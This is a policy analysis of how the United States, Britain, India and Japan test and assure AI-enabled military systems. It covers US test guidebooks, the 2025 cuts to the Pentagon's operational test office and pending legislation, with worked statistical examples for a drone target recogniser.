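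If the review process becomes law, the Pentagon will no longer be able to abolish it by rewriting a directive. At present it can.

### The 2025 guidebook: requirements and data

The directive requires the services to test AI in weapons but gives little detail on how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers methods. It describes itself as guidance for government test teams, so programmes are not required to follow it. Its premise is that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because the models have so many parameters. It concentrates on machine learning and treats software that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, which can be tested with ordinary methods.

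The drone's target recogniser illustrates the stages the guidebook covers, using invented numbers. Testers' work begins before anyone trains a model. Under the guidebook, testers should help make the requirements testable and inform the concept of employment, the plan for how soldiers will use the system. A requirement to "detect tanks reliably" is too vague to test, but testers could check whether the recogniser finds 90% of the tanks within a kilometre in daylight, with at most two false alarms per flying hour. These figures don't show whether the unit can cope with that many false alarms, or what it will do at dusk.

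The testers then check the data, which the guidebook treats as a test subject in its own right. They look for wrong labels by having a second analyst label a sample of the images. If 3% of the labels in the test set are wrong, even a perfect recogniser will score only about 97%, so the test cannot distinguish a good recogniser from an excellent one. They also look for near-copies shared between the training set and the test set. If both contain frames from the same flight, the recogniser can score well by remembering that flight.

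Coverage is harder to check. Five vehicle types, four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three altitudes and two cameras make 360 combinations. To rule out an error rate of 5% in every one, the army would need 59 independent images of each with no errors, or 21,240 images in total. It will probably have too few images for some combinations, but the testers can at least report which ones. They cannot use this count to find conditions that nobody listed, such as tanks parked inside barns.

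### Testing the model

The guidebook presents the confusion matrix as a way to score a model that sorts things into classes. The matrix is a table that compares the model's answers with the ground truth. Suppose the testers give the recogniser 1,000 images, each showing one vehicle, and 100 of the vehicles are tanks.

| | Recogniser reports a tank | Recogniser reports no tank |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a tank | 90 | 10 |
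| The vehicle is not a tank | 45 | 855 |

The recogniser is right on 945 of the 1,000 images, so its accuracy is 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that never reported a tank would be right on 900. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of real tanks that the recogniser finds, here 90 out of 100. Precision is the share of its tank reports that are correct, here 90 out of 135, or 67%.

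Precision also depends on how common tanks are. Suppose that only one in a hundred vehicles at the front is a tank. Among 1,000 vehicles, the recogniser will find nine of the ten tanks, but it will also mislabel 5% of the other vehicles as tanks, which is about 50 false alarms. Its precision falls to about 15%, although its error rates have not changed. An operator who read "67% precision" in the test report would trust the drone far too much.

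The testers can't choose the best setting for the recogniser without knowing how the army will use it. Most recognisers give each vehicle a score and report a tank when the score passes a threshold. At a lower threshold, this one might find 97 of the 100 tanks but raise 180 false alarms instead of 45. A scout who will send a second drone to look again may prefer that setting, but it would be reckless in a drone that attacks. The guidebook therefore ties testing closely to the concept of employment.

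The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. A proof might show that no change in brightness of up to 5% will alter the recogniser's output for a particular image. Trials cannot show this because there are too many possible changes to test. But the proof holds only for that image and that kind of change, so it would not cover an enemy's use of camouflage netting.

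### Integration and simulation

A drone can perform poorly even if its recogniser is good. Suppose the camera gets a clear view of 90% of the tanks in the search area, the recogniser finds 90% of those, and the radio delivers 95% of its reports in time. Multiplying these rates shows that the operator learns about roughly 77% of the tanks, even though no single component falls below 90%. The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. In heavy rain all three components get worse together, so the result will be much worse than 77%, and testers have to fly the complete drone in the rain to measure the drop. They also need to measure delay. If a report arrives three seconds late, a tank moving at ten metres a second is 30 metres from where the operator sees it.

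One safeguard in the guidebook is runtime assurance. A simple, well-understood program monitors the learned component and takes over if the drone is about to break a fixed rule, such as leaving its assigned area. Testers can check this program thoroughly, but it will not detect that the recogniser has misidentified a tractor as a tank, because no simple rule separates the two.

In the guidebook, simulation is meant to complement live testing. Testers can validate the simulator by rebuilding real scenes in it, as in the earlier forest example, but they need to compare results scene by scene as well as overall. Suppose the recogniser gets 84 of 100 real scenes right and 92 of the simulated versions. The gap is modest, but the recogniser could be right in both versions of 78 scenes, only in the simulator in 14, only in reality in 6, and in neither version of 2. The simulator would then have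 mispredicted the recogniser's real result in 20 of the 100 scenes. It may be adequate for estimating average accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which situations are dangerous. Even if the results matched in all 100 scenes, the simulator would remain unproven for decoys that the enemy has not yet built.

Operators take part in the last developmental tests. The guidebook's list of things to measure includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability. The drone then goes into operational testing.

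### The AI office's frameworks and the operational test manual

Directive 3000.09 tasks the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with advising on how to test AI in weapons. The office's 2024 test and evaluation strategy frameworks cover four areas: the AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who work with it, and its performance in operations. The guidebook incorporates these frameworks and overlaps with them on models and integration. The frameworks also cover operational testing, while the guidebook is limited to developmental testing but adds advice on contracts, requirements and certification.

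The Pentagon also has binding rules for operational testing. In addition to its instruction on operational and live-fire testing, it issued DoD Manual 5000.101 in December 2024 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. No equally binding rules cover how a programme should check its training data or score its model. Those checks come early, when, as CNAS observes, errors are cheapest to fix.

### The critics and the Pentagon's response

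The 2025 guidebook responds to two concerns from the 2023 National Academies study, that requirements are hard to set and that testing is separated from design. It gives testers a part in writing requirements and replaces a series of separate test events with testing throughout the system's life. The guidebook does not show whether programmes follow this guidance.

CNAS published its recommendations in March 2025, a month after the guidebook. It urged the Pentagon to place operators with developers early and to make models easier for operators to understand. It also recommended safety rules for testing uncrewed systems that reflect the lower risk to human life, which could make those tests more efficient. It also urged the department to turn its ethical principles into quantities that testers can measure. For example, one principle commits the department to minimising unintended bias. For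 the recogniser, this might become a limit on how much more often it mislabels civilian trucks in one region than in another. The 2023 directive had already told the AI office and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to write "concrete, testable requirements" for these principles. CNAS was still asking for them two years later, which suggests that the work had not got far.

Congress has since required a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 gives a team led by the AI office until June 2027 to write it, and the Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The act sets no performance thresholds, and it defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. That definition would exclude a target recogniser with 40 trained operators,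 although its errors could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the timetable can keep up with new models, which companies release many times a year.

The rules also have a gap on generative AI, because the Department of Defense left emerging issues in testing it to later releases of the guidebook. Directive 3000.09 is of little help with a language model that only advises commanders, because such a model is probably not a weapon system. Central Command was using a language model in this role in the Iran campaign a year after the guidebook appeared.

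The rules also barely cover how autonomous systems from different manufacturers behave together. The directive requires testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour, but the senior officials approve one weapon at a time, and their list of checks does not include a trial alongside other companies' systems. Two drones that each passed every test might both chase the same tank and let another tank escape, or one might swerve to avoid the other and lose its target. Ten types of autonomous system make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A software update to any one type means that nine of the pairs need testing again, and no army can run live trials of every combination after every update.

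Most of this testing would have to take place in simulation, and manufacturers can do it only if they have usable models of one another's systems. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of friendly forces. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems that would be responsible for joint training and for making the systems work together.

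## The 2025 cuts to US test oversight and the push for speed

The Pentagon's operational test office does much of the work of applying the department's testing rules to major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut more than half its staff. Since then, the department has set out to field AI much faster.

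### The May 2025 memorandum

Hegseth gave the order on 27 May in a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office had to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute, and do the rest with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the highest rank of career officials. The department had seven days to send dismissal notices to the civilians beyond those 30 and to end the office's contractor support. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

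The memorandum justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant work slowing the delivery of weapons. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees complained to Hegseth that the department had still provided no analysis to support the decision. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) notes that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the review.

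### Reconciling the figures

Published accounts of the cuts give different numbers because they count different things. Military Times reported in May 2025 that the office had 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. A reduction from 94 to 45 is a 52% cut, which is consistent with a defence official telling Defense News that the cut was more than 50%. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30.

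| What is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People at work, civilian and military | 94 | 45 (the memorandum's target) |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The two figures of 45 match by coincidence. The first is the memorandum's target for civilians and military personnel combined, and the second is the number of civilian posts alone, after the office regained some.

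Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 civilian posts were filled, 24 more than the 82 civilians in the Military Times article. The two counts may come from different dates, or the lower one may exclude civilians on loan from the armed services, whom the memorandum sent back.

The projected savings were more than $300 million a year. That is about $3 million for each of the 96 abolished posts, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending.

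The number of programmes under oversight stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, then fell to 173. GAO's table shows that 173 is the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense gives it as the number before them. The staff cuts do not explain all 92 removals, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or been cancelled. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the programme. The lawmakers asked in their letter how far the shortage of staff had influenced these decisions.

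Each civilian post now covers more programmes, even though the list is shorter. There were about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post in fiscal 2024, and there are now 3.8 (173 programmes and 45 posts).

### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports particular gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which testers need to assess how an AI-enabled drone behaves when jamming cuts its video link. The reorganisation also abolished two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies.

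The end of contractor support also cut off the office's access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages the data under contract, and work on that contract had stopped. During that time, officers who had just taken over a colleague's programmes could not look up how those weapons had performed.

The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the armed services. Lower-ranking action officers took over the deputies' work in addition to their own.

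GAO gave special attention to the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and quick fielding that bypasses many traditional steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Action officers feared that the armed services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this concern but did not find that any service had done so.

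Much of this evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, but the figures on posts and programmes do not depend on their opinions and support the same conclusion. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office had missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the office now has fewer of the people most likely to find such a defect.

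GAO made no formal recommendations. It suggested that Congress consider requiring oversight of middle-tier programmes, and asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts. It also raised the possibility of a test-data repository run by the Pentagon itself. Congress had separately ordered the director's office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, but it had not done so by May.

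Quade gave a more favourable account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), saying the office had kept its "objectivity and independence" while supporting faster acquisition. The office planned to use data from a system's whole life, including the manufacturer's own tests and early use by troops, which could spare the armed services many repeated tests. But the manufacturer has a stake in its own results, and an officer with nearly twice as many programmes has less time to check them.

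Outsiders have also found it harder to judge the office's work. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and the security approvals needed to run software on military networks. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational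 risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board cannot waive the operational tests that Title 10 requires for major programmes. But most of the rules written specifically for AI are the department's own, including Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. A major weapon that contains a target recogniser will still need its operational test. The board could presumably waive the follow-on tests after engineers retrain the recogniser, because those come from a department instruction rather than Title 10. It is unclear how often the board has granted such waivers.

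A law can also lose force without a waiver. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that under the new strategy, the assessment framework Congress ordered for AI models might emphasize safety less than the law's wording suggests.

The strategy also makes speed a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, who must enable the department to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon's AI office must set measures of deployment speed for the department's flagship AI projects, with monthly reports on the results.

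Thirty days is enough for some testing. In the earlier example of a language model that writes reports for a battalion commander, testers needed 2,995 reports without a serious error to show that fewer than one in a thousand was seriously wrong. If an expert needs half an hour to check each report, checking them all takes about 1,500 hours, or nine experts working full time for a month. The Pentagon could assign that many experts to an important task, but it would have to repeat the work for every other task and every new release. If a model failed in the fourth week, there would be no time to correct the fault and test again. A supplier can meet the criterion even if a unit waits longer before using the model, but officials who report on deployment speed every month have a reason to keep tests short.

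### What Memorandum 11 says on assurance

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, calls for both speed and assurance. It requires military and intelligence agencies to test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions, so a recogniser that worked in the desert but failed in the forest would not qualify. Like the department's own rules, the memorandum sets no numerical limit on how much performance a system may lose.

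Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects supply in wartime and also helps testers, because if a company silently updated a model it hosted, the test results would describe a version no longer in use.

The memorandum set a deadline of 3 October for standard TEVV methods. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The agencies will publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if money is available, but does not mention the operational test office.

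Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution, while Small Wars Journal emphasises that it drops the layered pre-deployment reviews its predecessor required. Both readings are fair, because the administration has kept the goal of trustworthy systems but has let agencies decide how much checking to require before use and told them to make frontier models available "without delay".

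### Whether testing causes the delay

The Pentagon argues that delay does more harm than fielding imperfect systems. In a November 2025 speech at the National War College, reported by Military Times, Hegseth said the department would take on more acquisition risk to lower operational risk. Acquisition risk is the chance of paying for something that performs poorly, while operational risk is the danger to troops and their missions, including from equipment that arrives too late. The argument has some force. If drones are already attacking a base, a defence that stops 70% of them today is more useful than one that will stop 95% next year.

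Critics reply that skipping a test can turn acquisition risk into operational risk, because soldiers then discover in combat the faults the test would have caught. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the strategy presents oversight and speed as zero-sum and turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

Early fielding is much easier to defend when testing continues in the field, which takes staff, expertise and access to data. Suppose a target recogniser mislabels 5% of vehicles, and two months of testing and repair would reduce this to 2%. A unit that checks 1,000 vehicles a month and starts using the recogniser at once will get 100 wrong labels in those two months, in return for two months of use. If engineers measure and repair the recogniser during that time, its error rate will then fall to 2%. If nobody measures it, the unit will keep getting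 30 more wrong labels a month than it would with a repaired recogniser, without knowing it.

GAO's December 2025 review also casts doubt on the idea that testing delays weapons. Programmes often blame their delays on problems that tests uncover, but according to GAO, many of these programmes had started from unrealistic plans, which the tests merely exposed. Testing late does little to speed up delivery, because flaws are expensive to fix by then.

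From its study of leading companies, GAO drew four practices that could make delivery faster:

- involve testers when the programme is choosing its acquisition strategy
- test in repeated rounds, starting with a basic version that is good enough to use
- give testers access to digital twins, which are virtual copies of the system, and to the linked design data behind them
- collect users' opinions throughout.

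A tester involved with the forest drones from the start might discover that the camera cannot resolve a vehicle under trees from the planned height. The army could then change the camera before buying thousands of drones. If testers discovered this only in the final operational test, the army would have to choose between a long delay and a drone that performs badly.

GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the other, which called for a formal process for users' input during testing, but it plans to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to test planning. As of March 2026,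 GAO still listed all 13 as open. The Army expects to revise its policies by the end of 2027, and the department's acquisition policies may not be ready until January 2028.

There is broad agreement about method, and Quade's annual report also calls for testers to join programmes early and for fewer barriers between the manufacturer's, developmental and operational tests. Disagreement is sharper over independent oversight. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the order. But involving testers earlier takes more of their time, and the operational test office now has fewer testers.

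### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would write requirements for AI weapons into law, putting them outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to give the operator enough data to monitor it. Testers could check much of this directly, for instance by timing how long a drone takes to break off after a stop command. The operational test office would have the vaguer task of ensuring that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures".

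The bill's incident repository could reveal patterns that no single unit would see. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 flights, and 20 units each fly 100 times a month. Each unit would see the fault about once in ten months and might dismiss it as bad luck. The repository would receive about two reports a month, enough for someone to notice a pattern. The House committee's reporting programme would cover vulnerabilities as well as incidents, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site.

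On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House published its version that day under the title *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 212 covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, two of the matters that GAO and the lawmakers had raised. Section 217 covers a "test and evaluation repository", which is easy to confuse with the incident repository. In the House Armed Services Committee's earlier draft, it was a central register of test facilities that the armed services could use.

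Title II of the House text, which covers research and testing, has no section heading that refers to criteria for AI weapons or to an incident repository. Title II of the Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), had no such heading either, so the absence does not show that the negotiators dropped the criteria or the repository.

The text was not yet law on 8 December. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a temporary measure to fund the government. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law. Such acts set policy but provide no money, so even with a stronger legal mandate, the operational test office would depend on a separate appropriations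 act for its funding. The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

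## Assurance rules in Britain, India and Japan

Britain, India and Japan each introduced rules for assuring military AI between October 2024 and June 2025. Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. Britain's rules cover almost all defence AI, from the first idea until the system leaves service. Japan's cover only the research and development of equipment. India has announced the principles of its framework, but the full text does not seem to be public.

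To compare the three countries' rules, suppose each country's army wants to develop the armed drone from the earlier examples, whose operator approves or rejects each target the recogniser proposes.

### Responsibility in Britain

Britain's main policy on defence AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose public part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy covers software that recognises objects in surveillance video, plans missions or supports personnel decisions, but excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of office tools. It would cover object-recognition software on an unarmed drone, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms.

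In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice, but even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. The cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement has to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also adapt requirements that do not suit their system if they assess and manage the extra risk. This flexibility is sensible for a new policy, but an outsider would find it hard to tell a breach from a permitted delay.

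Each major defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer ensures that every AI project has suitable assurance and that a competent person is accountable for each part of the work. When the developers hand the drone over to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board also sends the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

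These officers are managers. They do not develop, test or certify systems, and project teams manage most risks locally, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' first year. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or risky projects.

### How Britain grades risk

A project team must assess the ethical risks at the start and again after any material change that affects them. It gives the system one of five ratings based on the risks' combined impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve the system.

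| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation running the project, such as the Army |
| Major | Central bodies, such as the committees for military requirements and investment |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |

AI that helps to apply physical force merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. Teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is serious enough that someone at the top of the department should be responsible for it. Ministers may then have to approve them, though no published rule requires every lethal system to go to a minister.

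Outsiders cannot work out the drone's rating, because the detailed method is in Part 2 of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI ethics cards that the ministry's research laboratory helped create, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the public. Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2 and a growing library of case studies, which may also be closed to outsiders.

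Under the public text, the level of approval depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. For this drone, the main control is the operator. Suppose the recogniser proposes 20 wrong targets in a month. If operators reject 18 of them, two wrongful attacks remain, but if they are tired or rushed and reject only ten, the other ten remain.

A team that trusts its operators could therefore give the drone a lower rating and avoid senior approval before anyone has measured how many errors the operators catch. Residual risk is a reasonable basis for the final decision, since nobody plans to fly the drone without an operator, but a poor one for deciding who should examine the plan.

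The policy sets firmer rules for systems that go wrong. If the drone causes severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, the ministry must halt its development or deployment safely until people can manage the risk. If it behaves outside acceptable bounds in service, the Army must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

### The evidence a British project must produce

The drone's developers have to define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as daylight over desert from a height of 300 to 600 metres. They must show that the recogniser performs acceptably across that domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely outside it. In thick fog, for instance, the recogniser might stop proposing targets and alert the operator.

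They also need three separate sets of data. The first trains the model, and the development team uses the second to see whether the model has learned enough. A separate verification team then checks it on the third. This last check matters because developers usually try many versions. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 100 images, and each version is really 85% accurate. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will probably score about 91% by luck. Its score will usually fall back towards 85% on new images.

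The ministry warns separately about synthetic images, because a learned model can rely on features that a person would not notice, such as the texture of simulated sand. Images that look realistic to people may therefore still mislead the model, so the ministry recommends checking synthetic data by how the model responds to it.

JSP 936 sets no maximum error rate. The team must set its own performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. By the earlier formula, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 161 error-free trials for 80% confidence, 299 for 95% and 459 for 99%. Two teams could therefore hold their drones to the same error rate, yet one could test almost three times as much as the other.

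If the recogniser replaces human analysts, the team may be able to argue that it is "globally at least equivalent" to them. Suppose analysts mislabel 40 of 1,000 vehicles, including two ambulances mistaken for military vehicles, while the recogniser mislabels 30, including eight such ambulances. The recogniser makes fewer errors overall but is far more dangerous to the wounded. The principle is useful only if testers also compare the most serious errors.

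The team must also analyse which tasks belong to the operator and which to the machine, and show that people remain in control of the drone's effects. Users must take part in testing, including after engineers retrain the model. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one, so testers must check both the old and new abilities. For example, if the army retrains the recogniser on forest images, it must also retest it in the desert.

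The same standard applies to products the ministry buys. If the drone began as a civilian product, the team must identify how military use differs and test for any loss of performance. It must ask the supplier to justify confidence in any outside software or data in the system. For AI rated major or above, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology. If the remaining uncertainty about the evidence is too great, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

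Once the drone is in service, the Army must monitor its surroundings and performance at an "appropriate" rate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that this duty has not yet led to concrete contract terms. The Army could require the supplier by contract to test the recogniser every month on a few hundred newly checked images, and to repair it within a fixed time if its error rate exceeds a set limit. Without such terms, the Army might find that the recogniser has got worse but have no right to the data or engineers needed to fix it.

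### How far British organisations follow the rules

The UK Ministry of Defence appears to have published more about its progress than India or Japan. By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, including the armed services, the procurement agency and the nuclear weapons establishment, had appointed senior officers for responsible AI. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry still described its work as being at a "formative stage", and in their statements the officers all cited a shortage of qualified staff.

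The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024), from an earlier meeting, warn in a note on costs that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training and technical assurance. An army that appoints a senior officer on time may still struggle to judge the evidence about its drone if it has too few specialists.

The 2025 report concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity. This is the ministry's assessment of its own organisations. The report does not say how many projects received each rating, went to ministers or failed a test. The annual assurance statements and their supporting evidence would be more informative, but the public report only summarises the statements.

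Outside researchers have mostly examined the policy rather than individual weapons. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow. They reviewed the requirements and found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and human-AI interaction. They considered the policy a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills. Their study suggests where project teams will struggle, but they did not audit what those teams have done.

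In early 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee found that the Ministry of Defence had missed several targets in its digital strategy, according to the consultancy Guidehouse. This casts some doubt on whether the ministry can build its AI assurance on schedule, though the finding does not concern weapons testing.

Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information, based on its response to a freedom of information request. This may not breach JSP 936, which excludes common office tools when the risk is low. For AI within its scope, however, the policy requires any document or image made with AI to carry a statement that AI was used.

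*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises a more serious concern about weapons, criticising the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, which campaigns on the issue. Such records would be one of the few ways to find out whether the drone's errors in combat match those in its tests. If nobody counts the civilians killed in an attack, monitoring will miss some of the worst failures.

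No public audit or trial appears to show how a particular British weapon fared under JSP 936. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so the first review was due in November 2026, but it does not seem to have published a new version by early December. Its Defence AI Centre did publish practical guidance in 2026, the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook guides developers and suppliers through a system's life in line with JSP 936.

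### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ETAI, on 17 October 2024. DRDO (2024), the defence ministry's research and development organisation, lists its five principles:

- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy.

The framework sets criteria for judging whether a system meets these principles. Separate guidelines set out what developers and evaluators should do at each stage of development to satisfy the criteria. DRDO calls the approach risk-based, which normally means that riskier systems need stronger evidence. The announcement does not name the risk classes, list the criteria or describe any test.

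For the drone, the reliability principle might require a low error rate in rain, and the security principle might require a red team to try to fool the recogniser with decoys. At the launch, General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, emphasised that military AI must both work as intended and withstand enemy attacks. But readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the drone would need 50 trials or 5,000, or whether an operator would have to take part in them.

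A DRDO director general said the principles, criteria and measures applied equally well to other sectors. They may therefore be fairly general. A bank can test its loan software under the same heading of "fairness", but a target recogniser needs quite different tests.

It is also unclear who would approve the drone. Gowri (2025) describes a Defence AI Council that gives the armed forces strategic guidance on adopting AI and a Defence AI Project Agency that helps to carry it out. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group wrote the framework, and DRDO expects to play a key role in applying it. Since DRDO also develops military technology, it could end up assessing its own products unless the unpublished text provides for independent evaluators.

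India was considering a separate reform of flight testing when it launched the framework. DRDO's news bulletin reproduces a report that the defence ministry might create a National Aerospace Testing Establishment to combine testing of military aircraft, drones and airborne weapons. It would keep all flight-test data in one place and advise private companies from the design stage. It could test whether a drone flies safely and releases its weapon properly, but the proposal does not mention testing the AI.

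The law firm JSA says weak coordination and a lack of legal enforceability make India's military AI policies harder to put into practice. Some experts want a defence AI regulator. A regulator would have a clearer duty to reject poor systems than an agency whose job is to promote AI, but it would need its own testers to do this well.

There appears to be no public audit or trial result showing that evaluators have applied ETAI to a weapon, and no published revision from 2025 or 2026. India may be testing its systems thoroughly in private, but the announcement alone does not show whether it is.

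### How Japan sorts equipment by risk

Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the country's guidelines on 6 June 2025. In the Ministry of Defense's transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he links the ministry's use of AI to new ways of warfare and Japan's rapidly shrinking population. The ministry also wanted companies to know in advance what it would expect of them.

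The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) mainly covers prototypes that use machine learning. It sorts them by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability within the system to which the equipment belongs. If the output does not, the project is low-risk, and the project office checks its own work against a list of technical requirements, usually at progress meetings.

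If it does, as with the armed drone, the project goes through a legal and policy review before it starts. Reviewers, including legal experts, examine whether the concept can comply with international and domestic law. They ask, for example, whether the drone could distinguish military targets from civilians and whether its design includes measures to prevent excessive civilian harm. They also check that it is not a lethal weapon that operates "completely without human involvement".

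The ministry cancels a project if it fails this review and classifies it as high-risk if it passes. The drone would probably pass, because an operator approves each target. But at this stage there is no working recogniser to test, so the reviewers can assess whether the concept leaves room for human judgement but cannot yet know how long operators will have to check each proposed target.

That question belongs to the technical review, which takes place at several milestones, such as before the project begins, before design approval, before testing and before operational use. Staff with specialist knowledge of AI conduct it and consult outside experts when necessary. Their seven headings cover:

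- human responsibility
- operators' understanding of the system
- fairness
- transparency and the ability to verify how engineers built the system
- reliability
- safety
- compliance with the law.

Reviewing the project several times helps because reviewers can reject a bad design before the ministry pays for a prototype, then examine the test results before soldiers receive the drone. The weakness is that many of the questions concern intentions. Reviewers ask whether the team has "considered" security measures and realistic data, and a team could answer yes without showing that the recogniser works. The guidelines call for several measures of reliability but set no minimum score for any of them. The legal experts also do most of their work before these measurements exist, although the ministry says it will keep checking the legal requirements until development ends.

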